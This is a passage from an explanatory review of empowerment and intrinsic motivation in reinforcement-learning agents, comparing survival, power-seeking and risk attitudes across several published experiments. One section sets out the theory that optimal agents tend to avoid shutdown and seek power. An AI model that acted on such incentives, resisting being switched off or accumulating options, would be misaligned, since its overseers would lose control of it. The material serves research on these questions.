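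The other part is the curvature. A reward-driven agent is risk-neutral about its return, so any risk aversion has to come from the shape of the reward. If a designer gives one point per coin, the agent has no preference between 4 coins for certain and an even chance of 1 or 7. If the reward is instead the base-2 logarithm of the number of coins, the certain option is worth 2 points and the gamble averages about 1.4, so the agent takes the certain option while remaining risk-neutral about points. In a deterministic world, empowerment has this kind of logarithm built in.

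The comparison with reward fails in one respect, because bits of empowerment do not add up over time as points do. On the endless grid from the first section, an agent can reach 5 cells in one step and 13 in two, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits at a horizon of one and 3.70 bits at a horizon of two. Adding two one-step values gives 4.64 bits, which is too high because the sum counts different routes to the same cell separately.

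Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use a small example to prove the general point for mutual information. Chance puts the agent in one of two states. In one state it picks at random between two actions, and in the other it always takes a third. Over the whole path, the actions carry one more bit of information about the states than the sum of the separate steps, because the second action reveals which state chance picked. As with the umbrella in the rain, the action is correlated with the state but doesn't control it.

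They conclude that empowerment cannot be written as a sum of per-step terms. An agent can still use empowerment summed over steps as its objective, but a lifetime total of 40 bits is not an amount of information about anything. The agent stands to lose that total by dying, so how strongly it avoids death depends partly on a convention for adding up the per-step values.

### Three agents in the same worlds

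The most direct comparison comes from the same paper. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put an empowerment maximiser and a reward-driven agent beside an agent of their own design, which tries to keep its behaviour as varied as possible for as long as possible. They call this path occupancy. The agent maximises

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\alpha H(A\mid s_t)+\beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

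The first entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's own actions are, and the second how unpredictable their results are. The weights α and β set how much each counts. Empowerment treats the second entropy as a loss, so a negative β approximates empowerment. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, agrees, but thinks a negative β departs from the spirit of path occupancy. In most of the experiments β was 0, so only the unpredictability of the agent's own actions counted. A dead agent has one available action, doing nothing, so its action entropy is zero forever.

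The reward-driven agent received 1 point for each step it was alive and 0 afterwards. In the main comparisons with the path-occupancy agent, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also made the reward-driven agent act at random some of the time. They mostly chose how often it did so to make both agents live equally long, so the similar lifetimes are not an experimental finding.

| World and ways to die | Path-occupancy agent | Agent rewarded for survival | Empowerment maximiser |
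|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms with food in the corners; starvation | Stores energy and visits all four rooms | Stays near one food source most of the time | Alternates between the middle of a room and the food |
| Mouse and cat, one food source; starvation or capture | Lures the cat around an obstacle, about equally often in each direction | Uses the same trick, but up to 90% of its circuits are clockwise | No test |
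| Cart balancing a pole; tilt beyond 36 degrees or hitting the edge | Swings the pole widely and travels along the track | Holds the pole nearly upright | Holds the pole nearly upright |
| Four-legged robot; torso too low or too high | Walks, jumps and spins, with long excursions | Long periods with little movement | No test |

In the four rooms, the reward-driven agent could act at random on 45 per cent of its steps and still live as long as the path-occupancy agent. An agent that moved purely at random starved before it had seen much of the arena. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe where the empowerment maximiser went but do not compare its lifetime with the others', so the experiment is evidence more about its habits than about how well it survives.

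The agent's behaviour in the four rooms depends on their layout. It used the greedy rule with a horizon of five steps, so it could foresee starvation only shortly before its energy ran out. The rooms were five cells wide and the agent could move diagonally, so the food in a room was never more than four moves away. In a much larger room, the same agent might foresee starvation too late to reach the food.

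When balancing a pole on a cart, the empowerment maximiser and the agent rewarded for survival behaved almost alike. The survival reward favours the upright pole because it is furthest from a fatal tilt. Empowerment favours it because an unstable balance amplifies small pushes, as with the pendulum. The safest position is also the one with the most control, so the experiment cannot show which the empowerment maximiser would choose if the two positions were far apart.

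The path-occupancy agent took more chances. In a deterministic world with α = 1 and β = 0, it chooses an action that leads to state s′ with probability proportional to $e^{\gamma V(s')}$. A fatal action leads to a state with V = 0, so its weight is 1 and its probability is never zero. Suppose one of two actions is fatal, the other leads to a state with a value of 5, and γ is 0.98. The safe action has a weight of about 134, so the agent chooses the fatal one about 0.7 per cent of the time. If the safe state has a value of 20 instead, the chance falls to a few in a billion. The agent is therefore careful when it has a lot to lose and takes more risks when its prospects are poor. A greedy empowerment maximiser takes the action with the highest score and never picks a fatal one for the sake of variety.

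The agents also respond differently to noise. In one version of the cart experiment, the motor sometimes failed on the right half of the track. With β = 0, the path-occupancy agent spent less time there as failures became more common. With β = 1, it favoured the unreliable half, which could shorten its life considerably. An intrinsic objective can therefore make an agent careful or careless about noise, depending on the sign of one term.

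A small change to the objective can even make an agent stop avoiding death. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested an agent that measures its action entropy relative to a uniformly random choice among the available actions. The best possible score is then zero in every state, and a dead agent achieves it by doing nothing. The agent they tested wandered at random and died quickly.

Kiefer thinks the problem is more basic, because when a real organism dies, its body breaks down and the entropy of its matter rises. Death is a low-entropy state only in toy models that ignore this, so an agent seeking entropy should find death attractive unless someone has already separated the agent from its environment. This objection is strongest against agents with a positive β. It is weaker against empowerment, which counts the many ways a body can decay only if the agent's actions select among them. But someone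 must still specify which variables are an empowerment maximiser's actions and what happens to them after death.

### How a budget changes a reward-driven agent

Reward-driven agents also acquire attitudes to risk that nobody wrote into the reward. The assistant in the first section was one example. It comes from a model known as a survival bandit, in which an agent makes up to T choices among actions with known outcome probabilities. Each reward changes a budget b, and play stops for good at zero, so the agent experiences a reward of R as max(−b, R). With t for the current round, its best action is the one that maximises

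$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(-b,R)\big]+\sum_{b'>0}P(b'\mid b,a)\,v_{t+1}(b')$$

where v is the value of continuing from the new budget b′. The first term encourages gambling, and the second, which counts only the futures that the agent survives to see, encourages safety.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues classify a choice by what it maximises, and prove conditions under which an optimal agent will make each kind.

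| Type of choice | What the chosen action maximises | Where the optimal agent tends to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | The expected reward, counting losses in full | Large budget |
| Survival-incentivised | The probability of surviving the next round, or all remaining rounds | Small budget, many rounds left |
| Risk-seeking | The expected gains from good outcomes, ignoring the size of the bad ones | Small budget, few rounds left |

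One action can fit more than one type. The agent is risk-neutral if its budget exceeds the number of remaining rounds times the largest possible loss, because nothing can then ruin it and it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

For survival over the next round, the condition compares the safest action with the alternatives. Let Δp be its advantage in survival probability, ε the immediate reward the agent gives up by choosing it, and $\bar v$ and $\underline v$ the highest and lowest values of continuing, across the budgets with which the agent could still be playing. The agent is certain to choose the safest action if

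$$\Delta p\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon+\bar v-\underline v}{\bar v}$$

Suppose the safe action gives up 6 points and the future is worth between 650 and 700 points. The safe action is then better if it raises the chance of survival by 8 percentage points. Over a longer horizon, the future is worth more, while the difference in its value between good and bad budgets need not grow as fast. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore expect ever smaller advantages in survival to be enough, although this step is an informal argument, not part of the proof.

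For survival to the end, the safest action is optimal if its survival advantage multiplied by the budget is at least the return the agent gives up by choosing it. The risk-seeking condition works in the opposite direction. Near the last round the agent has little future left to protect, and with a tiny budget it has almost nothing to lose, so only the possible gains matter. All of these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

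Their gambling example shows the effect clearly. A silver coin always pays 1, while a gold coin wins or loses 10 with equal probability, so its average payoff is 0. An agent with no stopping rule would have no reason to choose gold. But if the agent starts with 1 and has one round to play, gold leaves it with either 11 or nothing, an average of 5.5, while silver leaves it with 2. With three rounds and the best play afterwards, starting with gold gives an average final budget of 6.875, against 6.5 for silver. With ten rounds, silver leads to a certain 11 and starting with gold averages only 10. The agent's willingness to gamble therefore depends on how many rounds it has to play, even though its reward stays the same.

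The assistant follows the same pattern over a much longer stretch. Jarne Ornia and colleagues report that it stops choosing the risky action somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. By a rough calculation, two extreme answers would bring its budget from 10 to 30, with about a 10 per cent chance of ending the conversation on the way. Asking for detail eleven times would bring it to 21 with no risk, but would lose about 6 points a round compared with a good answer, so the safer option is worthwhile only over a long future. In simulations with ten randomly generated actions, agents with small budgets similarly gambled over short horizons and played conservatively over long ones.

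Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin game to five language models from 2024 and 2025. Over three rounds, the three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when prompted to compute for as long as they needed, and silver when prompted for a quick answer. The other two models chose silver. Over ten rounds, all five chose silver. They present this as a qualitative illustration, and the models' written answers are a reason for caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice in the ten-round game, but it wrongly valued the last gold coin at zero, as if the agent would have to bear its losses in full. Its three-round calculation had correctly cut those losses off.

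A designer can prevent such gambles by adding reward to the outcomes of a safer action, provided that none of them overlap with the outcomes of the dangerous one. In this model, increasing the penalty for the worst outcome has no further effect once the penalty exceeds the budget.

Empowerment has a similar floor, because a state can't be worth less than zero bits. An empowerment maximiser therefore treats dying without doing damage and dying while destroying everything nearby as equally bad. But its score doesn't depend on a budget unless a resource such as energy affects what it can do, so the conditions above don't apply to it directly.

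### Why most rewards favour keeping options open

Reward-driven agents can also resemble empowerment maximisers when there is no budget. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. Going left switches it off for good. Going right takes it into a hall with three rooms, where it must pick one and stay forever. The robot cares almost entirely about the long run, so only the reward in its final state matters. Any four different reward values can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. The highest value falls on being off in 6 of these and on one of the rooms in the other 18, so the optimal policy goes right in three cases out of four.

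The theorem generalises this counting argument. It applies when the possibilities that one action leaves open include a copy of those that another leaves open, once the states are relabelled. "Most" here means that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set of possibilities as favour the smaller one. When γ is close to 1, the possibilities that matter are the states or cycles in which the agent can remain. Being switched off is only one of these, so optimal policies tend to avoid it.

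Turner and colleagues also define a measure of power, which is the average return an agent could achieve if someone gave it a reward function at random:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the best achievable return from s under reward function R, and the fraction in front rescales the result. If the rewards of the states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a state that leads to N permanent final states has a power of N/(N + 1). The hall has a power of 0.75 and an empowerment of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, while the switched-off state has a power of 0.5 and an empowerment of 0 bits. Both measures rise with the number of options, but more slowly as options accumulate. Unlike empowerment, power stays above zero at shutdown, because a random reward function gives some reward for being off.

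The two agents differ more in how they behave than in what they measure. A reward-driven robot crosses the hall and settles in whichever room gives the most reward. An empowerment maximiser would stay in the hall if it could, because entering any room leaves a robot with no further choices.

The theorem's most important limit in practice is that it counts reward functions, but designers choose a specific one. A designer who wants the robot to switch itself off can pick one of the 6 orders that make this optimal. The theorem also covers only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent observes completely, and a trained agent may be far from optimal. It does not apply without the required symmetry between the sets of options, even if one set is larger.

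It is also a poor guide to how much danger an agent will accept. Suppose the passage to the hall destroys the robot 99 times in 100, and destruction gives the same reward as being off. If any room gives more reward than being off, the optimal robot still goes right, because even if it is destroyed, it gets the same reward as it would by going left. The robot does prefer to keep its options open, but it will accept almost any risk to do so.

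### Does a universal reward maximiser maximise empowerment?

*Universal AI Maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) makes the stronger claim that universal agents seek power both because it helps them secure reward and because increasing their own control is part of what they maximise. Universal AI here means AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. Self-AIXI is a variant that learns to predict its own actions and uses those predictions in place of an exhaustive plan. Hayashi and Takahashi base their claim on interpreting one of the terms in the Self-AIXI framework as variational empowerment.

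Variational empowerment is the decoder-based quantity from the previous section, which compares the probability of an action once the result is known with its probability beforehand. A term of this form equals the capacity of the channel from actions to future sensor states only if the decoder is accurate and the distribution over actions is the one that conveys the most information. A reward maximiser chooses its actions for a different purpose.

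The two objectives can lead to opposite choices. In a simple world with two doors, one door leads to a sealed room where every action has the same result and the agent earns 1 point per step forever. The other leads to a workshop where the agent can bring about a thousand different results but earns nothing. Once AIXI has learned this, it chooses the sealed room, where its empowerment is zero, while an empowerment maximiser chooses the workshop.

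Hayashi and Takahashi also argue that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI under suitable conditions, which is a problem for the stronger reading of their title. If the empowerment term kept Self-AIXI in the workshop, it would receive no reward and so would not match AIXI. To match AIXI it must end up in the sealed room as well, and then the term has no lasting influence on where it goes. The term may well affect how Self-AIXI learns and explores, but the agent does not maximise empowerment in the sense of channel capacity.

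Kiefer cites earlier work describing empowerment as a special case of active inference, a theory in which agents act to make their observations match what their internal model expects. This holds when every policy is equally risky, where "risk" means the gap between the outcomes an agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers. The agent's preferences then don't help it choose between policies. In the sealed-room world they would, because only one of the two doors leads to the reward.

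## Why does an empowerment maximiser avoid death and dead ends?

A dead agent cannot influence anything, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that seeks high empowerment therefore has a reason to stay alive, even though its objective contains no explicit term for death. It has a similar but weaker reason to avoid traps and other places with few ways out. The argument is sound, but seeking empowerment protects the agent less than one might expect. The experimental evidence ranges from counts over thousands of games to illustrations of single runs.

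### Why death scores zero

In the simplest models, death is an absorbing state in which no action has any effect. The sensor reading may still change after death, for instance because lava keeps flowing around the body, but it changes in the same way whatever the agent tries to do. Knowing the action therefore removes no uncertainty about the reading:

$$p(s'\mid a)=p(s')\ \text{for every } a\quad\Rightarrow\quad I(A;S')=H(S')-H(S'\mid A)=0$$

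This holds for every mix of actions, so the maximum over mixes is also zero. Since no state scores below zero, an agent with a correct model of a world without randomness takes a fatal action only when every alternative also scores zero.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, extend this reasoning from death to lesser losses. They treat a terminal state as the extreme end of two scales: how hard a change is to undo and how narrow a range of futures it leaves. Smashing a glass jar, for example, is much harder to undo than taking off its lid. They argue that an empowered agent should avoid any path that is likely to shrink its later options. They also claim that agents with more empowerment are, on average, better able to avoid death.

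That last claim doesn't follow from the definition. Empowerment measures what the agent could bring about within its horizon, and this can be a lot even when the agent is likely to die soon afterwards. An agent in a well-stocked workshop has high empowerment even if the roof will collapse one step after its horizon ends.

### A grid with a fatal edge

We can calculate exactly how far an empowerment maximiser stays from danger. In this example, the agent is on the endless grid from the first section, where it can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions, but everything beyond a straight edge is fatal. The sensor reports the agent's position, or "dead" if it has crossed the edge.

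In n steps, an agent far from the edge can reach any of the 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in a diamond around it. On the last safe row, the edge cuts the diamond in half, leaving (n + 1)² cells. The agent can also step over the edge, and death adds one more distinguishable reading, so the total is (n + 1)² + 1.

With a horizon of one step, an agent on the last safe row can reach 5 states (4 cells plus death), the same number as in the open, so it has no reason to move away from the edge. It still won't step over, because its empowerment would fall from 2.32 bits to 0. With a horizon of five steps, it can reach 61 states in the open but only 37 from the last safe row, or 5.93 and 5.21 bits, so it retreats.

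The score falls because so many of the agent's possible futures now end the same way. The agent has 3,125 action sequences of length five, and from the last safe row 1,567 of them cross the edge and produce the same reading. Mohamed and Rezende derive that, in a deterministic world, the capacity-achieving mix weights each sequence by one over the number of sequences that end in the same state. The 1,567 fatal sequences therefore share a total probability of 1/37, the same as the single sequence that takes the agent five cells straight away from the edge.

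More generally, suppose d safe rows lie between the agent and the edge, with d smaller than n. The edge then cuts (n − d)² cells off the diamond and adds one reading for death:

$$N(d)=2n^2+2n+1-(n-d)^2+1$$

The table gives the values for n = 5. The last column replaces the fatal edge with a wall that the agent can bump into without harm.

| Safe rows between agent and edge | Safe cells in reach | Empowerment near a fatal edge (bits) | Empowerment near a wall (bits) |
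|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 5.21 | 5.17 |
| 1 | 45 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| 2 | 52 | 5.73 | 5.70 |
| 3 | 57 | 5.86 | 5.83 |
| 4 | 60 | 5.93 | 5.91 |
| 5 or more | 61 | 5.93 | 5.93 |

With four safe rows between the agent and the edge, the edge puts exactly one cell out of reach, but dying counts as one more reachable outcome and offsets the loss. The agent therefore backs away until it has four safe rows and gains nothing by going further. For any horizon n, it keeps n − 1 safe rows.

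The last column suggests that the agent keeps its distance from the edge because it has fewer places to go there, rather than as a safety margin. It stays five rows from a harmless wall, one more than from a fatal drop, because a wall takes away cells without adding the option of dying. Its distance from the edge would be much the same if crossing were merely impossible. The danger shows only in the final step, since the agent will walk into a wall and stay where it is but won't walk off the edge.

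The numbers also depend on what the sensor records about a dead agent. If it records where the body lies, the agent on the last safe row can produce nine different readings by dying in nine different places. This raises its total from 37 readings to 45, or 5.49 bits. The agent still retreats to the same row, but gains less by it.

### Building bridges over lava

The best-known experiment on survival is the lava world of *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. Salge, Glackin and Polani put an agent in a small block world similar to Minecraft. The agent can move in four directions, climb one block, and carry one block at a time. It dies if lava occupies any of the six cells next to it, after which it can no longer move. The world is deterministic, and the agent has a perfect model of it. The agent follows the greedy rule, and estimates the 15-step empowerment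 of each possible next state by counting the different positions that 1,000 random action sequences lead to.

In one set-up, a stream of lava separates the agent from the larger part of the world. The agent picks up an earth block one cell away from the stream, places it over the middle of the lava and walks across. The agent only ever compares the states one step ahead, so it builds this bridge without planning it. Carrying a block gives it more options than carrying nothing, and once it is beside the stream, placing the block gives it even more. The paper shows one representative run and reports, without a count, that nearly all agents began by building a bridge.

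The bridge suggests that the agent is not simply cautious. It could have stayed in its own area, away from the lava, but it worked beside the lava because there was more room on the other side. This is safe in a deterministic world with a perfect model, so the agent has no reason to leave a margin for error. The next section covers how it behaves when it might slip.

The second set-up is a more direct test of survival. Lava starts in the corner opposite the agent and spreads every five turns. At first the agent moves to the middle and does various things that have nothing to do with the lava, since all its actions leave about 55 to 65 positions within reach. From around turn 10 the lava starts to cut off sequences and the scores fall. The agent then usually does one of three things:

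- It puts a block down at the level of the lava and stands on it. This was the most common outcome, and the island was sometimes a single block on which the agent then did nothing.
- It digs a hole, covers it and excavates tunnels underneath.
- It combines a dam with a trench, which stops the flow and keeps part of the surface free.

No agent died in about 50 trials, but that is a small sample. If the trials are independent, an agent with a 6 per cent chance of dying in each one would still have about a one in twenty chance of surviving all 50. Salge, Glackin and Polani also didn't run an agent that acts at random, so we can't tell how hard it was to survive.

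The recorded scores are better evidence for the mechanism than the survival rate is. Once an agent is on its island, the actions that lead off it score clearly lower than the others. When an agent in a cave stands just under the ceiling, removing a block would let the lava in, and the score for that action drops to zero. In both cases the agent avoids the action. Agents in caves have hardly anywhere to go right after dropping into the hole, and they regain their options only by digging.

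Some of this caution may come from the sampling. In the exact calculation for a deterministic world, the proportion of action sequences that are fatal doesn't matter as long as the agent can still reach the same places, but it does affect an estimate made from a random sample. Suppose ten outcomes are possible. If all are equally likely under random actions, 50 samples will find about 9.9 of them on average. If 91 per cent of the sequences lead to death and 1 per cent lead to each of the other outcomes, 50 samples will find only about 4.6. The true empowerment is 3.32 bits in both cases, but the estimates are about 3.3 and 2.2. Salge, Glackin and Polani use these same two distributions to test their method, without reference to death, and point out that the method favours outcomes that many sequences can reach. An agent that samples will therefore stay away from places where most random behaviour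 is fatal, which is sensible but isn't part of the definition of empowerment.

They expect that an ordinary agent with a large penalty for touching lava would also survive. But they argue that the penalty would not make the agent dig caves or connect islands to regain its mobility, as empowerment does. That is plausible, but they did not test such an agent.

### When being caught is not the end

Mohamed and Rezende tested their method, VIM, in similar worlds, with the agent seeing only images and looking five steps ahead. In a maze, lava flows from a source at the bottom and eventually fills everything. The agent can stay safe only by walling off the entrance to a corridor, and it does so. In another test, it protects itself with bricks in a single corridor. In a third, a physics simulation, the agent and a predator are rolling spheres. Empowerment is highest away from the predator, and the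 agent learns to escape.

All three are single illustrated runs. Mohamed and Rezende do not report how many runs they made, how often the agent got caught or how long it lasted. The later difficulties with VIM described above are another reason not to rely heavily on these pictures.

Unlike the worlds above, these have no absorbing state. Lava sends the agent back to a reset, the predator moves it to a random new place, and after either one the agent has as much empowerment as its new position offers. The zero-empowerment argument therefore doesn't explain why the agent runs from the predator. It probably runs because its position after capture is random, so a sequence of moves that ends in capture carries little information about where it ends up. This effect of noise would also keep the agent away from a harmless machine that moved it to random places.

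### Running from ghosts

The largest test with counted results is a version of Pac-Man without pills or a score, described in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2013). Three ghosts hunt the player through a maze. They take the shortest path but prefer routes that no other ghost is using, so they tend to surround the player. A caught player can no longer move. The player has a fairly accurate model of the ghosts, and its performance is measured by the number of steps it survives.

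The player uses a method called soft-horizon empowerment. It lists the possible action sequences over the next n steps, then looks m steps further to forecast how much control each sequence would leave it with. Anthony and colleagues tried every combination of n from 1 to 4 and m from 0 to 4. For each combination they ran 100 games from each of three starting positions, or 6,000 games in all.

With m = 0, the player didn't try to avoid the ghosts, and increasing n did not help. It survived longer with m = 1, and longer still with each further increase in m. It needed a combined horizon of about three to four steps to survive for long. The player did better with n = 2 than the general trend would suggest, which Anthony and colleagues attribute to the layout around one of the starting positions.

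The player with m = 0 differs from the greedy agent defined earlier, although this setting is described as equivalent to standard empowerment. That equivalence would seriously undermine the claim that empowerment maximisers avoid death. The greedy agent scores the state it will be in after its next action, and a state in which it is dead scores zero. The player with m = 0 picks a sequence of actions for what it contributes to the empowerment of the present state. By that measure, a sequence that ends with a ghost catching the player is as good as one that ends in any other distinguishable outcome. The player's mistake is to carry out imaginary actions that serve only to measure a state. The extra m steps correct this by taking into account what the player could still do afterwards.

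I conclude only from these games that avoiding death depends on the agent evaluating the states its actions lead to, which empowerment as a measure does not guarantee.

The surviving players also liked to have one ghost in the cell right behind them, and often moved back and forth between two cells until a nearby ghost got into that position. They did not do this when other ghosts were close enough to surround them. A ghost directly behind the player is completely predictable, which gives the player more control over the game. Anthony and colleagues add that this control includes always having the option to die at a moment the player chooses. There is no count of how often the behaviour occurred, but it fits the grid example, where the possibility of dying adds slightly to the agent's score, so an agent can avoid death and still prefer to keep it available as an option.

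### Moves that cannot be taken back

A dead end reduces an agent's empowerment for the same reason death does, but to a low value instead of zero. If an agent whose sensor reports only its position drops into a nine-cell pit with no way out, its empowerment can never again exceed log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Whether it jumps in depends on its current empowerment.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* describes a type of agent that cannot climb, so if it digs down, it can't get back up. It usually stays on the surface. Its empowerment score there is higher than the positions it actually visits would suggest, because the calculation includes the positions below ground that it could still reach by digging. The paper mentions a variant called sustainable empowerment that counts only states from which the agent could return.

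An empowerment maximiser avoids losing options within its horizon, but it doesn't avoid irreversible moves as such. If it expects no such loss, it may make a move it can't undo, even when it gains nothing by it. Anthony and colleagues placed a player on top of a wall between two rooms. It could drop into either room but not climb back. Looking two steps ahead, it could reach nine positions whether it stayed on the wall or dropped down, so its empowerment was 3.17 bits either way. It left the wall in all 1,000 runs, dropping to each side in about half of them. Anthony and colleagues attribute this to the way their method forecasts later empowerment. With a simpler rule that compares only the average number of reachable positions, the player chose at random among the tied options and stayed on the wall in about a third of the runs.

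Anthony and colleagues tested this further in puzzles based on Sokoban, a game in which the player can push boxes but never pull them, so one wrong push can trap a box for good. They gave the player no goal. In the simplest puzzle, a box blocks the only door. In each of 1,000 runs, the player chose 2 of 256 four-step sequences. With a forecast of m = 3 further steps, about half of the chosen sequences pushed the box to one side of the door, while most of the others pushed it into the doorway, where it blocked the way through. With m = 5, the player delayed the choice, ending up next to the box without having moved it in 93 per cent of cases. From there it could reach 38 different states, against 31 after clearing the door, because it could still push the box either way.

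A harder puzzle has three boxes, each in its own small room, with only one way for the player to get it out. A wrong push traps the box permanently, and the player can no longer move it. Of about 268 million possible 14-step sequences, only 13 fully recover a box. The player chose four sequences in each of 100 runs.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered as far as possible | 81% | 43% | 69% |
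| Recovered at least to one step short of that | 93% | 53% | 82% |

Finding such rare sequences is impressive for a method with no goal. In 35 per cent of runs, the four sequences included a full recovery of every box. The result is less informative about avoiding irreversible mistakes, because the sequences are only possible plans and nobody recorded what an agent would have done with them over a longer game. In every run the sequences included moving all three boxes in some way, but in 47 per cent of runs none of them got box 2 out or nearly out. Some of those pushes may well have trapped it. Anthony and colleagues attribute the poor result with box 2 to the horizon, because 14 steps are not enough to bring it through the door.

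### Survival in a larger world

Crafter is much larger than the small worlds discussed so far, and the agent sees only part of it at a time. Ji and colleagues report that their SEE agents learn to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons there. Early in training, the agents also learn to build a "house" at night, when enemies appear. The house is an enclosure made of whatever the agent can place, including plants and crafting tables.

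The evidence for this is mostly pictures. The main examples of tool use, house-building and fighting all come from one training run, and selected scenes from the other four show more agents changing their surroundings. The achievement count given earlier covers all five runs, but it measures progress through the game. Ji and colleagues give no figures for death rates, survival times, how often the agents build houses or whether they keep building them later in training.

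It is also unclear how much of this behaviour comes from seeking empowerment, because random skills control most of each episode and Ji and colleagues list house-building among them. Building a house may therefore be something an empowered agent is able to do rather than something it does to stay empowered, and a picture of the house can't be used to tell which.

The designers counted only the inventory, leaving out health, hunger and thirst, because otherwise the agent would have gained empowerment from precise control over its health, including the ability to lower it. As a result, health matters to the agent only because a dead agent can't collect or make anything. This is a fairly pure case of the zero-empowerment argument, and it is encouraging that the agents appear to fight for their lives on that basis alone.

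The most useful comparison is with an agent rewarded only for staying alive. Ji and colleagues write that such an agent learns survival skills but none of the more complex crafting. Salge, Glackin and Polani expected a similar result from a lava penalty, and the agent rewarded for survival behaved similarly in the four rooms of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues. But Ji and colleagues give no numbers for the comparison and don't say which agent lives longer. If the agent rewarded for survival does, the empowerment maximiser takes a greater risk of dying to get its tools and materials.

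## How does an empowerment maximiser weigh noise and gambles?

An empowerment maximiser avoids noise that hides the effects of its actions. It is indifferent to how widely an action's payoffs vary, as long as the result still reveals which action it took. It will also accept a chance of dying if the prize is large enough, because death reduces its empowerment by only a finite number of bits. The evidence on noise includes an experiment. The results on payoffs and gambles are derived from the definition of empowerment and the usual decision rules, and published work supports some of the steps.

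### Noise that hides the effect of an action

Noise raises the second term of the mutual information, H(S) − H(S | A), since the reading now varies even when the action is known. Suppose the lamp from the first section shows the wrong colour 11 per cent of the time. If the agent presses each button half the time, H(S) is still 1 bit, but

$$H(S\mid A)=-0.11\log_2 0.11-0.89\log_2 0.89\approx 0.50$$

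so the capacity is about half a bit. The table gives the capacity for other error rates.

| How often the lamp shows the wrong colour | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 |
| 1% | 0.92 |
| 11% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| Always | 1 |

The first errors reduce empowerment the most. Raising the error rate from 0 to 1 per cent removes 0.08 bits, while raising it from 49 to 50 per cent removes almost nothing. A lamp that is always wrong gives the agent as much empowerment as one that is always right, because the agent can press the other button.

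Noise that is unrelated to the agent's actions doesn't reduce its empowerment. If a second lamp beside the first flickers at random, H(S) and H(S | A) both rise by 1 bit, so the capacity stays the same. The agent therefore avoids noise only when it gets mixed up with the results of its actions.

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues compare two states. In the first, each of two actions always leads to its own outcome. In the second, each of three actions reaches its own target 23 times in 30 and each of the other two targets 7 times in 60. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment and the second only 0.57, so an empowerment maximiser prefers the two certain outcomes to the three unreliable ones.

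Ji and colleagues compare an empowerment maximiser with an agent that will later receive a random reward function and then pick the best action for it. They find that this second agent does better with the three unreliable actions than with the two certain outcomes. However, their method gives rewards a variance of 3 in the example with three targets, instead of 2. If the variance is 1 in both, the agent can expect nearly the same reward from the two certain outcomes (0.56) as from the three unreliable ones (0.55). Either way, an empowerment maximiser gives up far more to avoid noise than an agent preparing for an unknown task would.

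### Keeping away from agents it cannot predict

The water-filling shortcut originally assumed the same amount of noise in every state, so an agent that used it could not prefer quiet places to noisy ones. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani removed this assumption and tested the revised method on two disc-shaped agents moving on a flat surface.

At each time step, the first agent turns by up to 45 degrees and then accelerates. If the two agents collide, they bounce off each other unharmed. The first agent always starts heading north-east, and the second starts at a fixed point. The experiment has three versions of the second agent: one turns at random, one moves in a straight line that the first agent knows in advance, and one cannot move.

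To score a starting position, Salge and colleagues allowed five possible turns at each of four steps and simulated each of the 625 resulting sequences 10 times. From these 6,250 runs, they calculated how the turns and the first agent's final position and speed varied together. This gave them the effect of the turns and the amount of noise at that starting position, from which they calculated the capacity using water-filling.

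Empowerment was the same everywhere the agents could not meet. Where a collision was possible but not certain, it dropped substantially if the second agent moved at random, but only slightly if that agent moved in a straight line or stood still. Empowerment was higher in some areas where the agents already overlapped, because overlapping agents push each other apart like compressed springs and the first agent can partly steer the extra speed.

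Salge and colleagues then let the first agent move by the greedy rule from many starting points. Only three of its paths ended in a collision when the second agent moved randomly, but most did when the second agent moved in a straight line.

The evidence is a plot with one run per starting point, and the paper gives no collision rates. The method also treats any nonlinear effect of the turns as noise, so even a perfectly predictable bounce may lower the score a little. Since this applies to both moving agents, it probably doesn't explain the large difference between them. I find the experiment convincing about the direction of the effect, but it provides little evidence of how large the effect is.

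The agent in this experiment avoids situations where it can't predict where it will end up, but it would still run into a predictable obstacle. Salge and colleagues note that it would avoid all collisions if collisions slowed it down or broke its motors. They suggest that a designer could get strict obstacle avoidance by giving the agent a model in which contact breaks it. They concede that an algorithm written for obstacle avoidance would do better if that were the only goal.

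What counts as noise depends on the agent's model. Salge and colleagues imagine a robot on London's crowded Oxford Street and speculate that it could move closer to people whose movements it had learned to predict. An agent might therefore gain in the long run by spending time near unpredictable people and learning to predict them. The agent in the experiment could not do this because its model was fixed and it looked only a few steps ahead. It therefore treated uncertainty that it might have reduced by learning as if it were true randomness.

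### The spread and size of payoffs

Suppose one action yields 0 or 100 with equal probability, another yields 40 or 60 with equal probability, and the agent can tell all four results apart. Both average 50, but the standard deviation is 50 for the first and 10 for the second. An agent with a variance penalty would choose the second.

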